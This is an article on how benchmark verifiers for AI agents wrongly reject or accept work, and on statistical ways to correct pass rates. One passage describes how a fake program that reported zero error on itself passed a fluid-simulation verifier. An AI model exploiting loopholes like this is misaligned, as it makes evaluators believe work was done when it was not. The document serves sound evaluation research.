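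The team recorded 28 defects in its own verifiers, of which 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false accepts. In all but one case, the team first blamed the model. These counts can't be read as error rates, because one defect may affect a single run or every run of a task.

Some of the false rejects came from numerical tolerances that were too tight. The team had checked each verifier by running its reference implementation, but this did not test whether the method prescribed in the specification was accurate enough to pass. So they solved every case with the prescribed method and recorded the error. They found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet, and deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was reachable.

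The outage report could have the same problem. Suppose the engineers who caused the failures wrote down the exact start times, the verifier allows one minute of error, and the logs record the shop's state every five minutes. The reference answer passes, but an agent with only the logs has to guess. The designer can check for this by asking an engineer to work out the start times from the logs alone.

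Liu and colleagues found other defects by looking for agents that failed in the same way. Three models gave identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference because the reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference, and the reference was wrong. The faulty reference had passed earlier tests because the expected answers came from the same program. The team recommends adding expected answers worked out by hand.

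When several models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, their agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. Four submissions once agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference value. The program that made the reference had repaired a shape with crossing edges before measuring its area, and the grading program had not. Similarly, if three agents put every onset in the outage report exactly one hour early, the designer should check the time zones before deciding whether the agents or the reference is wrong.

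Both false accepts were serious. One verifier required 90% of cases to pass, which allowed one failure among 13 circuit designs, so a provably wrong circuit could pass. The other verifier graded a fluid simulation program partly on an error figure that the program itself reported. The researchers tested this verifier with a 134-line program that did no simulation, copied formulas from the specification and always reported an error of zero. After they renamed one output field, the program got full marks. They withdrew an earlier claim that the task showed agents could write real solvers. The verifier should have calculated the error from the program's output.

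### Why audits find opposite kinds of error

Liu and colleagues found mostly false rejects, whereas most of the defects in *Veritas*'s audits of official verifiers made the verifiers too lenient. Differences in the benchmarks and in the methods used to search for defects probably each explain part of this.

Liu and colleagues found many of their defects by investigating unexpected failures. When a strong model fails an apparently easy task, somebody looks for the reason, but a wrong submission that passes looks like a success, so nobody investigates it without a separate reason to be suspicious.

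Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, used a search that was even more skewed toward finding false rejects. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. After a model filtered these further, human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the remaining tasks as broken. One verifier required particular labels and log formats that the instructions never mentioned. Another accepted only one interface for a translated program, so it rejected correct translations that used a different one. A verifier that accepts almost anything produces a high pass rate, so the first filter would have removed its task before human review.

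In the *Veritas* audit of τ²-bench, by contrast, a task could have many near-misses but had only two equivalents, both very close to the reference solution. Such a test can easily miss a verifier that rejects a different but valid approach. The outage suite has the same bias, with seven near-misses and three equivalents.

SWE-bench Verified shows why a benchmark's tests need to be checked both for rejecting valid solutions and for accepting wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The final benchmark has 500 of the tasks that passed this screening, and a later study found that the tests for 26 of them still accepted wrong patches.

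Agents' actual submissions can supply tests of both kinds. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts and grades from many runs, and says that if a frontier model has a 0% pass rate across many attempts, the task is probably broken. For the outage task, an engineer should read the strongest agents' low-scoring reports to find false rejects, and a sample of reports with perfect scores to find false accepts.

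### When the ground truth is wrong

None of these tests reliably detects a false entry in the ground truth. The reference submission passes because it repeats the entry, and the equivalents and near-misses contain it too.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, disputed four entries in EVMbench, OpenAI's benchmark of smart-contract vulnerabilities. The benchmark classes all four as high severity, but OpenZeppelin argues that the attacks don't work.

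| Claimed attack | Why it fails, according to OpenZeppelin |
|---|---|
| Withdraw from a pool again before the first withdrawal finishes | Each withdrawal still reduces the attacker's balance, and the whole transaction is undone if the balance would fall below zero |
| Reuse a signed payment voucher on another network | The signature includes the network's identity, so it isn't valid elsewhere |
| Drain a deposit by making a subtraction go below zero | The programming language version used here stops the transaction when that happens |
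| Cancel one order twice and collect two refunds | The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the second requires an owner |

OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the result. It sells audits by human experts, recommends that such experts review benchmarks, and ends its review by announcing its own work on AI security tools. It also wrote the signature code it defends in the second case. But its arguments concern what particular code does, so anyone can check them by attempting the attacks. Its interest therefore matters less than it would in a dispute about how severe a flaw is.

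OpenZeppelin reviewed only entries from audits after August 2025, and all four disputed entries come from contracts for Tempo, a payments network. We therefore can't assume that the rest of EVMbench has a similar error rate.

OpenAI's announcement does not address the review. It now lists 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, without explanation, and the difference of three doesn't match the four disputed entries.

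OpenZeppelin says that four wrong entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard. This holds for the closely ranked agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, which used the original 120 entries. But four entries could not have changed first place, because Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 vulnerabilities and the next agent found 45.

OpenZeppelin recommends requiring a reproducible attack for every entry and having a process for settling disputes. EVMbench's separate exploit tasks, in which an agent must carry out a working attack, cover only 24 of the original 120 entries. For the outage report, the equivalent is to recreate each fault on a copy of the shop. If lowering the memory limit doesn't make the checkout fail, the engineers should reconsider that reference finding.

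### Measuring a verifier's errors

Once people have graded a sample of submissions, the designer can calculate the verifier's false-accept rate among the wrong ones and its false-reject rate among the correct ones. Small samples can be misleading, because a verifier that accepts none of 30 wrong submissions could still have a false-accept rate of nearly 10%.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that allows for chance, combines both kinds of error and hides their direction. Suppose people have judged 50 reports correct and 50 wrong:

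| | Correct reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | False-reject rate | False-accept rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient verifier | 50 | 20 | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Strict verifier | 30 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |

The lenient verifier would be the more dangerous one for training, but kappa doesn't distinguish them.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of submissions that are correct. A verifier with false positive and false negative rates of 10% has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the submissions are correct, but 0.43 if only 5% are. A low kappa on a hard benchmark can therefore be due as much to the small proportion of correct submissions as to the quality of the verifier.

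Zhang and colleagues use a version of kappa that counts every missing verdict as an error. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers written with a scaffold called pi had the highest kappa, 0.67, on the submissions they judged, but they gave no verdict on 67 of 189. Counting those as errors lowers their kappa to 0.05. The lower figure is the better guide for somebody who needs a verifier for every task, though pi's main problem seems to be missing verdicts rather than wrong ones.

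### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

A designer who knows both error rates can correct a pass rate with a simple formula. Suppose agents submit 1,000 outage reports, 400 of them correct, and both error rates are 10%. The verifier accepts 360 of the correct reports and 60 of the wrong ones, for a measured pass rate of 42%.

The correction works backwards from the 42%. If *p* is the observed pass rate, *a* the false-accept rate and *b* the false-reject rate, the estimated true rate is

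$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

which here is (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80, or 40%. The formula goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges.

Verifier errors raise an agent's score when its true rate is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and lower it when the true rate is above that. If the two error rates are equal, the threshold is 50%, so weak agents look better than they are and strong agents look worse. If both are 10%, the errors also shrink the gap between two agents' scores by a fifth.

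Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates widens the gaps between scores again but never changes the ranking. The ranking can change only if the designer measures the error rates separately for each agent. This may be necessary because a verifier can make more mistakes on one agent's style of answer than on another's.

The error rates themselves come from a sample, which adds uncertainty. If people have graded *m*₀ wrong and *m*₁ correct submissions, and the verifier has scored *n* others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

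$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_1}}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

With 1,000 scored reports and 50 graded reports of each kind, the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 32% to 48%. The correction moved the estimate by only two points, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing how uncertain the pass rate is. Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by grading a small pilot sample first, then choosing how many correct and wrong submissions to grade next.

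### When the correction fails

The formula divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, the same quantity that determines whether a model can learn from a faulty verifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small. If both error rates are 40%, the divisor is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. If the divisor is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong work equally often, and no correction is possible.

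A small graded sample can leave the result inconclusive even when the verifier is fairly accurate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two versions of an interactive test, with 48 graded examples for each. The automatic scores differed by 11.3 percentage points, and the correction reduced the difference to 3.2. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7, so it could not show which version did better.

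The verifier must also make mistakes at the same rates on the graded sample as on the submissions being scored, although the share of correct work can differ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of criticisms of scientific papers were similar. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. The graded sample had no pairs in which people wrote both criticisms, so the researchers assumed that the same rates applied to those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

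A verifier's error rate on single findings can't be used to correct its pass rate for whole reports. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct findings and the errors are independent, it will reject 34% of perfect four-finding reports when every finding has to pass. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a judge that monitors agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, but its reported failure rate was per conversation turn.

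The same paper argues that when such an insensitive judge reports no failures, nobody can work out the true failure rate without human grading. A judge with a one-in-five chance of catching each failure has an 11% chance of missing ten in a row.

### Correcting graded scores

The formula for pass rates doesn't work for an average F1 or any other graded score, because a verifier that gives 0.6 to a report worth 0.5 has made neither a false accept nor a false reject. Lee and colleagues describe an extension to more than two categories, which could handle the three credit levels of a single finding. For the score of a whole report, the designer needs people to grade a random sample on the same scale.

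Prediction-powered inference combines that sample with the verifier's scores for all submissions. One version, PPI++, estimates the true average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{v}_{\text{all}} - \bar{v}_{\text{sample}})$$

where *h̄* is the average human score in the sample, *v̄* is the verifier's average over the other submissions or over the sample, and λ controls how much the verifier's scores count. Suppose the verifier gives an average of 0.52 to 1,000 outage reports. Engineers grade another 100 from the same agents and give them an average of 0.44, while the verifier gives those 100 an average of 0.50. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.44 + (0.52 − 0.50), or 0.46. If the verifier's scores are only loosely related to the engineers', a smaller λ gives a more precise estimate. At 0, the estimate is simply the engineers' average.

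The sample must be random and come from the same agents and tasks as the other reports. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased when the sample differs from the other reports. The engineers should also grade without seeing the verifier's scores. If the gap between the engineers' and the verifier's scores typically varies by about 0.2 from report to report, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. That is enough to detect a verifier that overrates reports by 0.06, but not to distinguish two agents whose averages differ by 0.02.
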